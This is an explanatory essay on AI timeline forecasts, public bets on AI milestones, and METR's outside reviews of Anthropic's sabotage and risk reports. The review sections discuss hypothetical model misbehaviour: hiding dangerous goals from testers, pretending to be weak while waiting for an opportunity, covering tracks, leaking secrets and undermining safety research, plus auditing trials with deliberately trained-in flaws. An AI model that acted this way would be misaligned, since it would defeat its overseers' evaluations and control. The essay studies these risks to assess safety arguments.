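At the end of December 2025 the project released a new model, which combined the two old ones and dropped RE-Bench. It kept the kind of curve that titotal had criticised most. Lifland's central value was that each doubling needs 8% less progress than the one before, down from 10%, so the curve still reaches infinity. The new model also forecast a different milestone, the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates therefore can't be compared directly with the old dates for a superhuman coder.

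Readers kept arguing about how long a time horizon such systems would need. One told the AI Futures Project that an engineer might spend ten years of a career actually writing software, so 80% success on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and 80% success on 200-year tasks obviously would be. Going from ten years to 200 takes another 19 months if growth is steady, but only three on the original superexponential curve, so the shape of the curve matters much more than the threshold.

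In April 2026, the project moved its forecast dates earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), its August revision, reports that the dates moved slightly earlier again and that the forecasters were somewhat more confident because their model and evidence had improved.

The critics would still be right about the speedup error even if new evidence returned the forecast to its original date. Suppose the evidence brings the forecast forward by nine months, exactly cancelling the correction for the error. If Lifland had left the error in, the same evidence would have given him a date about nine months too early. Even if a superhuman coder arrived in August 2027, the original code would still have been wrong. Other errors in the model would have pushed the date too late by about as much as this one pushed it too early.

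The known corrections to a short-timeline model may lean toward later dates because of who looked for them, so it would also be a mistake to treat each flaw as evidence that AI will arrive late. Johnson and titotal both thought the model produced its dates too easily, so they had more reason to notice errors that made the forecast too early. Errors can also make a forecast too late. The project points to an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which correcting some key estimates moved the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

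### What both sides signed

The best-known rival to *AI 2027* was *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At first the two sides argued in public. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attacked six of their theses, including that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI and that people can control it without solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, and one section explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views.

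In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

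The most important points of agreement concern strong AGI, which both sides define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that until it exists, AI will behave like a normal technology. When AI automates one task, people will move to others, and the tasks it can't yet do will hold back the rest. They also agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether and when companies will do so.

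All of them thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". They also thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

Some of this agreement means little, because forecasters with very different expectations can all say that something is possible. But both sides also expected benchmark scores to rise quickly, so high scores, though often used to judge the debate, do little to show which side is right. Kapoor and Narayanan think benchmarks are poor measures of real work and expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors accept that there is a gap between benchmarks and real work, but think that some benchmarks, including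 RE-Bench, are important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

The signatories are firmer on policy. They wrote in Asterisk that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They argued that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also said that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection. In their view, governments need enough technical expertise to follow what companies are doing, and should watch for any attempt to improve AI rapidly in secret.

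The two sides still disagree about what would make strong AGI safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect controls other than alignment to provide much of the safety. *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. They also disagree about how anyone could build such a system. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress, while *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. When the essay appeared, both sides were working on measurements that could show in advance which future was coming.

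## Public bets on AI milestones

The two sides of the *AI 2027* debate ended up looking for measurements that would show in advance who was right. Bettors have to agree on the measurement before they start. They name an event that someone else can check, a deadline and the odds, and whoever is wrong loses in public. Bryan Caplan, a George Mason University economist who bets often, sees no shame in losing. In his Bettor's Oath, which the forecasting site Metaculus reprints, he writes that "a betting loser has far more honor than the mass of men" who merely talk.

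Betting odds only set a limit on what each bettor believes. Someone who risks $4 to win $1 should be more than 80% sure of winning, but she could be 81% sure or 99% sure. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires the probability each side actually holds. In August 2026 five people bet at 4 to 1 on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The odds imply a 20% chance of such growth. If one bettor gave it 25% and his opponent gave it 15%, its arrival would favour the first by a ratio of 1.7. If they gave it 60% and 2%, the ratio would be 30, though the stakes could be the same.

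The table lists the main bets in this section. The side named first bet that the event would happen.

| Bettors | Event and deadline | Stakes | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v. Christiano | AI able to win olympiad gold by 2025 | Reputation | Yudkowsky won in July 2025 |
| Barnett v. Caplan | AI gets an A on five of six exams by January 2029 | $500 each | Deadline ahead; Caplan expects to lose |
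| Tomás B. v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by January 2026 | $500 each | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Nathan Helm-Burger v. Barnett and Besiroglu | Two of seven milestones by January 2030 | $1,500 v. $500 | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Brundage v. Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | $20,000 v. $2,000 | Deadline ahead |
| AI Futures Project v. Basch | Superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | $100 each | Deadline ahead |
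| AI Futures Project v. Kulveit | *AI 2027* at least as accurate as an older scenario, as of April 2028 | $100 v. $800 | Deadline ahead |

### A gold medal in mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects AI to leap from modest abilities to overwhelming ones. Paul Christiano expects a more gradual climb, with AI visibly speeding up the economy first. They debated this in November 2021 and agreed on one clear bet, on whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Christiano left out a rule that the AI's code be public before the contest, because Yudkowsky objected that he could then lose even if the technology existed.

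Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano scored the bet in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favour. A gold medal would be twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view (16%) as on Christiano's (8%), so Yudkowsky would gain one bit. No gold would be only 1.1 times as probable on Christiano's view (92%) as on Yudkowsky's (84%), so Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit. Someone who trusted the two men equally would move to 67% in favour of Yudkowsky after a gold, but only to 52% in favour of Christiano without one.

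Christiano would have had to win nearly eight such bets to make up for losing one. This was fair, because he thought he would win 92% of the time. His expected gain was 0.04 bits by his own probabilities, and Yudkowsky's was 0.05 bits by his. Both therefore had reason to think they would probably learn very little.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*). OpenAI said it had tested an experimental model under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language (*OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*). Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet.

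The result supports faster progress more than it supports Yudkowsky. He also thought a gold was unlikely, and a commenter who gave it 30% beat him by almost as large a ratio as he beat Christiano. Christiano was about as doubtful as the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 8.6%, but he thought most people working in deep learning would give more than 16%.

Christiano had also written down how losing the bet would change his views. He would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a sudden leap from 30% to perhaps 50%. He added that he would raise these probabilities less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Both conditions held, since AI won gold only in the last year and the winning systems all failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest.

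In 2022, a former juror for a Romanian contest also warned that a program built to work mechanically through geometry and certain kinds of algebra could win gold in a lucky year with little general ability. OpenAI said its model used only general-purpose techniques, so its gold is better evidence about AI in general than the bet's terms required.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky found so little to bet on

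Christiano admitted that the olympiad mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. It also had little bearing on whether companies will invest heavily in AI before it becomes overwhelming, because proving theorems earns little money. He thought other questions did bear on these issues, but the two couldn't find one they disagreed on.

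Yudkowsky suggested several events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view of the future than under his own. These were ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first, and he expected the second only after people had confronted the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on the doubling, but Yudkowsky would win that bet only if the world ended before it happened. Christiano proposed paying out once the end looked too close to allow four more years of progress, but conceded that this was unsatisfying.

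They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could risk a surprising prediction too, but found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. Both views allow many years of impressive AI without catastrophe. The two views differ sharply about the last few years before AI becomes overwhelming, when there may be little time left to settle a bet.

### Caplan's exams

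In January 2023 Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course, and it earned a D. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, challenged him to bet that AI would keep doing badly. Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

*AI Bet!* sets out the terms of a bet between Caplan and Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, with one attempt at each, and mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok if he thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair. Caplan bet because he believes new technologies overpromise and underdeliver at least 95% of the time. A reader replied that anyone who relies on this figure will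 usually be right but will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious.

Three months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, an A and the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam had an independent 50% chance of an A, an AI would have an 11% chance of getting at least five As in six exams, so he had been roughly 89% confident of winning. After GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

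Caplan worried that his published answers had entered GPT-4's training data, so he gave it an exam that he had never discussed online. GPT-4 earned another A, with 74 out of 90 (Caplan, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). He refused to concede, partly because inflation was shrinking what he would owe, but he told The Guardian that he would probably lose (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023). The formal test, with six exams and a final count, need not take place until 2029.

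### Seven milestones and an early surrender

Barnett had earlier been on the other side. In April 2022 someone argued online that there was a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered with an offer to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven things would happen:

- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU.
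- AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test.
- AI wins olympiad gold.
- A company trains one model with about $1 billion of computing hardware, or with a comparably huge amount of computation.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving cars make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

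They offered even odds for a January 2026 deadline. For January 2030, takers had to risk $3 to win $1. Only two people ended up with a bet, one for each deadline.

Readers objected that someone who thinks dangerous AI is 30% likely can sensibly refuse a bet worth taking only if she is more than 75% sure of winning. Barnett answered that the milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone worried about AGI should think them much more likely than dangerous AI. A few readers were unconvinced because an AI might take over by hacking or writing software without ever learning to wash dishes. Either way, the shortage of takers was weak evidence that worried people didn't believe what they said.

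Barnett conceded and paid in March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and Tamay Besiroglu followed in December. Neither had lost under the bet's terms. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, for example, but the terms required more than 80% on each of its 57 subjects. Barnett thought any win would be on a technicality.

His explanation is more useful than the result. He had accepted its creators' claim that MATH was hard, then downloaded it and found that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. The best earlier score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. Incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. The computing milestone required only that an existing trend continue for another three and a half years. He still thought he was right about the dishes. He needed no hindsight about AI to see the problems with the other milestones, and an outside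 reviewer could have told him about most of them before he bet.

Conceding a bet early lets people learn from it sooner, but it settles the bet on the loser's forecast instead of the event itself. One of the winners recognized this and reserved the right to return the money if progress was slower than expected. The 2025 olympiad gold was later one of the two milestones the takers needed.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

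In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. A panel of judges decides whether each task was feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

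At these odds, the bet was worthwhile for Brundage only if he was more than 91% confident of winning. Marcus only had to think Brundage's chance was below 91%, so the terms warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Each man has also promised to donate his own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation.

Three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and to make a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs it to do at least one of these three. In January 2025 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. If Brundage put his own chance at 91%, a win would be evidence for his judgement over theirs by 5.3 to 1, and a loss would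 be evidence for theirs by about 9 to 1. The bet, which has fifteen months left to run, is much more informative than the olympiad one, provided that people agree on what counts as Pulitzer calibre.

*AI 2027* also invited bets. Besides Basch's wager on the superhuman coder, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues confirmed one with the researcher Jan Kulveit, who doubts that the scenario will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if it does and receives $100 if it doesn't, so the team profits on average if the new scenario has more than an 11% chance of matching the old one. The team member who announced the bet still thought it was "basically giving money away to Jan".

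Most of the other offers depended on whether AI would start improving itself explosively in 2027 or 2028. Ten bets on that question would be little more informative than one. The team instead asked for conditional bets on what else would happen if it did, which could distinguish between people who agree on the date but expect different consequences.

### Being paid after a catastrophe

A person who correctly bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect. In 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms Caplan details in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

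The bet works like a loan that the borrower repays only if he survives. Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the deal mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. This makes it hard to infer how likely Yudkowsky thought doom was. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he could expect a profit only if he thought doom was at least 35% likely, but if his alternative was 5.5%, he could have accepted while thinking doom almost impossible. Yudkowsky also said he was trying to use Caplan's talent for always winning his bets to save the world.

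Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn, another pessimist, later accepted the same kind of bet for $250. Colbourn also made one for €10,000 on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. With sums that large, the optimist starts to worry about getting his money back. Suppose a pessimist receives $10,000 now and promises $20,000 later. If he has to lock up $20,000 as security, he has $10,000 less to spend before the predicted end than if he had never bet, which defeats the purpose. A reader of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* made this objection and asked why Colbourn didn't simply borrow. Colbourn answered that he could only get loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

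People can also bet on something that should happen well before a catastrophe, such as a government restricting AI development. The loser can then still pay, but a wrong guess about politics can decide the bet. Prepayment lets people bet on the catastrophe itself, and it works for small sums between people who trust each other.

### Long waits and unreliable opponents

Bets on ordinary milestones also tie up money. Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to gain $500 over nearly eight years. Even a certain win would return only about 3.8% a year, less than many people would expect from shares. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to replace a long bet with a series of two-year contracts, so that people could settle part of it as their expectations changed. This shortens the wait, but each payment then depends partly on changing opinions and not only on the final event.

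A bettor may die or refuse to pay. Barnett prepaid his $500 to Caplan, so payment now depends only on Caplan's honesty, and Caplan's heirs keep the money if either man dies before the bet is settled. The five people who bet on growth set no money aside, although $300,000 is at stake, and rely on their reputations instead. They adjust every payment for inflation and split the wager into three bets between named pairs, so each person knows whom he must pay or collect from. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, will have any winnings sent to charities working on AI safety and similar risks, where the money might still do some good if AI has made him rich.

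### Wording a bet that someone can judge

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet that within three years AI would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes. He claimed victory after three months. Readers protested that the pictures were not quite right, and the head of Surge, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked his staff to judge them. They ruled against Alexander. He waited for the full term, and *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that the official judge, the writer Gwern, agreed in 2025 that he had won. Without outside raters, he might have persuaded himself and many readers in 2022 that he had already won.

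Bettors usually name a neutral judge, though some do without one. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan judges his own $5,000 bet on world output up to 2044. Bettors can also settle the details before the result is known. Before the 2025 olympiad, a bettor on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* posted the conditions for conceding. The AI could make many attempts at a proof but had to submit just one, with no partial credit.

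The growth bet is the most carefully specified of these. Output per person must rise at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet. If official statisticians ever count AI systems as part of the population, the bettors will still divide by the number of humans. If the increase is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate.

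A bet with precise terms can still fail to test the prediction behind it. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between two people, at $5,000 against $25,000, that a crash would happen by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as two of three events: OpenAI's annual revenue below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's data centre revenue below $8.5 billion in some quarter. AI revenues then grew so fast that, as a commenter pointed out, the conditions had almost certainly become impossible to meet. If investors lost most of their money tomorrow, the person who predicted a crash would still lose the bet. The two could have avoided this by defining the thresholds as falls from the latest peak, just as the growth bettors measure rises from the latest peak.

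### Who agrees to bet

Christiano was uneasy that he, rather than Yudkowsky, held the more unusual view of the olympiad. A gradualist who followed AI mathematics closely might have said 40%, and the result would have favoured gradualism over Yudkowsky by 2.5 to 1. Each man had also thought about the question for only a few hours. When a commenter argued that doubling Yudkowsky's credibility would be far too strong, Christiano largely agreed.

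People may also take bets they expect to lose. Barnett thought from the start that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it because he stood to win $1,500 and lose $500, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they have more than a 25% chance of winning.

By 2023 Caplan had won 23 bets out of 23. He had argued on Econlib that one win may be luck but a long run of wins almost certainly comes from superior judgement. If each bet had been a coin toss, he would have had about one chance in eight million of winning them all. But if he accepted only bets he was 95% likely to win, he would have had a 31% chance of a perfect record. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* makes a similar point about his skill in choosing which claims to bet against, and a commenter there adds that he has never said how many bets he turned down. Picking out exaggerated claims is a different skill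 from forecasting an arbitrary question.

The best way to make public bets more informative is to have more bettors and more questions. Christiano wanted a larger portfolio of bets with Yudkowsky for this reason. Prediction markets let anyone join, and early traders on the olympiad question put the chance of gold at 58%, far above either man's estimate. It would also help if people stated their probabilities when they declined a bet, since refusing one set of odds reveals as little as accepting it.

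### Winning the bet and being wrong about the theory

After Barnett conceded, a reader told him to accept the claim he had bet against, that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. He refused. His median date for AI that could do very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that would radically transform human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war and other delays between the two milestones.

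Barnett was right that his concession didn't prove the claim. Suppose that people who expect dangerous AI soon gave the milestones a 90% chance, and people who don't gave them 45%. Reaching the milestones would favour the first group's view by 2 to 1, while missing them would have favoured the second's by 5.5 to 1. On these numbers, the bet could provide stronger evidence against short timelines than for them. Still, Barnett considered the milestones relevant enough to move his predicted date for transformative AI by 23 years.

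Caplan responded to GPT-4's marks in a similar way. He told The Guardian that the economic effects would come sooner and be larger than he had thought, but that they could be ten times his old estimate and still not be huge, because telephones and electricity took decades to spread. Both men may be right, but a skeptic who always finds a new reason to dismiss the latest milestone would respond the same way. To tell the difference, one has to ask which consequences would change their minds.

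The growth bettors did this by betting on the consequence itself, so no benchmark score can trigger their payout. The writer Freddie deBoer took the same approach from the skeptical side in 2026, offering Alexander a bet that the American economy would still look normal in February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes the argument for this approach, that official statistics are harder to reinterpret later than words like AGI. But deBoer wins only if all his conditions hold, including unemployment of no more than 18% and no broad occupation losing half its jobs. He could therefore lose on a single statistic even if the economy as a whole looked much as he expected. Ten independent conditions with a 95% chance each would all hold only about 60% of the time. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put his chance at 60% in February 2026.

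Measuring growth doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, either. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether 15% growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

The best-known bet between an optimist and a pessimist has the same weakness. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich thought population growth would exhaust the Earth's resources, while Simon thought people would find new supplies and substitutes. The prices fell, and Ehrlich paid.

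Simon's win is weaker evidence for his theory than its fame suggests. Metal prices also fall in recessions and when new mines open, and they can fall for a decade while supplies slowly run down. If Simon's theory made a fall 70% likely and Ehrlich's made it 40% likely, the result favours Simon's theory by 1.75 to 1, which would raise an undecided person's confidence in it from 50% to 64%. Ehrlich also feared damage that has no market price, such as the loss of species, and metal prices don't measure that. If the bet had started in a year when metals were unusually cheap, Simon might have lost even if he was right about human ingenuity.

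## Outside reviews of AI companies' own risk arguments

A company deciding whether to release an AI model has to rely on an argument that the model is safe enough, because it can't wait years for a bet to settle. The people who write that argument usually work for the company, which wants to sell the model. Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several of these arguments and asked outsiders to review them. The main reviewer is METR, the testing group whose future findings were the best shared crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

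### The pilot report of 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that the model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. It gave no probability, because it thought the possible routes to catastrophe were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on one. The argument rested mainly on three claims:

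1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine routes to catastrophe, such as the model undermining safety research. It was least able to rule out the model leaking company secrets, which it also considered the least direct route to catastrophe.

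Two groups reviewed the draft. One was Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had access to all the same information. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team checked the facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. Its members were assigned to challenge the report, but unlike the scripted advocates in Nemeth's experiments, they could say what they believed. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

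The other reviewer was METR. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff could see the unredacted report, the internal team's draft critique, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. To check the answers, it asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, but it managed only one interview before publication.

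One of METR's questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who saw only the finished text would probably have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

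### The inferences METR found weak

METR's main objection was that the second claim might not adequately support the third. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals came largely from tests of its behaviour, and those tests mean little if the model can deceive the testers. The second claim was supposed to rule this out, but it covered only complex tasks. METR thought that keeping quiet about a bad motive might be simple, so a model that failed at every complicated deception could still hide its motive.

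Other objections followed the same pattern, in which the evidence was real but supported less than Anthropic had inferred from it:

- Anthropic cited the ease with which people can trick Opus 4 as a sign that it would fail at complex plans. METR replied that a capable model can also be easy to trick.
- Anthropic argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people give weak models less to do. METR thought such a model might prefer to wait for a better opportunity.
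- In trials, auditors had found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR pointed out that these flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the trials did little to show that auditors would find a subtle one.

METR still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because Opus 4 was not very capable. Even a harsh reviewer would probably have reached the same verdict on a model that still made mistakes in two-digit arithmetic, so the agreement is weak evidence that the review was independent. The pilot was a better test of whether an outsider could find faults in the reasoning.

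By that standard it did fairly well. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 and 9, although some of these are new. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the two reviews and the drafting led them to substantially revise their account of the threats, and led the company to change how it trains models. They largely agreed with the reviewers but did not accept every concern, and thought more time would have settled some of the disagreements.

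### When the conclusion is right and the argument is not

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports under it. It published a separate sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR found more to criticise in these documents than in the pilot.

Much of the criticism was about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three at first said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. It reported the final result as none of the 16. Because Anthropic rechecked only the alarming answers, the follow-up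 could only lower the count.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, criticised this follow-up but repeated that all five had changed their answers. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrected this after Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also learned that the most skeptical answer on the form was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold.

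METR judged the evidence in the February Risk Report inadequate but agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. In March it had likewise said it would be less confident about sabotage if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. These are sensible reasons for a reader to worry less, but a company can't use them to decide on a release, because they exist only after the release.

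Later evidence lends support to one of METR's objections from May. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR answered that AI could dramatically speed up research while people still chose its direction. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Human researchers still remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026).

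The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and that the speedup falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR was also checking its own earlier argument. But even the low figures represent acceleration without full automation, the possibility Anthropic's argument had left out.

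### A verdict that arrived sixteen weeks late

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

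This is the closest METR has come to a negative verdict, and it appeared sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. By then Anthropic had finished training two newer models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that the company would publish its own analysis of its position under its policy, but he did not announce a pause.

The Next Web's headline concerns a different kind of failure. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had been off for a large set of contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. METR's review of the February report had covered only automated research, not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons. METR said so openly, but anyone who heard that outsiders had reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report could easily have assumed they had checked all of it.

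### Who pays, who chooses and who can publish

METR is financially independent of Anthropic in the usual sense. It took no payment for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR reports raising about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill.

Access is a bigger problem than money. Anthropic chose METR, and METR can't do this work unless a company lets it in, so it has some reason to avoid being so harsh that companies stop inviting it. There is no evidence that this softened any of the reviews, and METR did call the February evidence inadequate. But a company might never invite an evaluator it expects to be harsher, and the public would then have no review from that evaluator to compare.

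Anthropic has also had varying control over what METR publishes:

| METR's review | Verdict | Anthropic's control | Effect on METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Agrees that risk is low | Checks the text for secrets before publication | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Agrees, with two major objections | Can redact, or veto publication | One minor issue reworded |
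| February Risk Report, May 2026 | Agrees, but finds the evidence inadequate | Can redact, or veto publication | None |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Research is about twice as fast | Can redact anything non-public | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic never used its veto on these reviews. It let METR say publicly throughout the 2026 reviews that they were under way, so people would have noticed if Anthropic had blocked one. But a veto may still influence a reviewer who knows about it, even if the company never uses it.

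The November redactions had a larger effect. Anthropic says it keeps some information confidential because it could help people misuse its models, and some because it is commercially sensitive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish added that explaining exactly what was speeding up the company's research would give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

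The argument for redaction is reasonable, and a critic who worries about fast AI progress should take it seriously. But redaction also means that outsiders learn least about the questions where they most need a review. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty. A second evaluator with the same access could test that interpretation without making the evidence public.

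### Evaluators inside the building

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI promised to do the same, and both companies later signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026), the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

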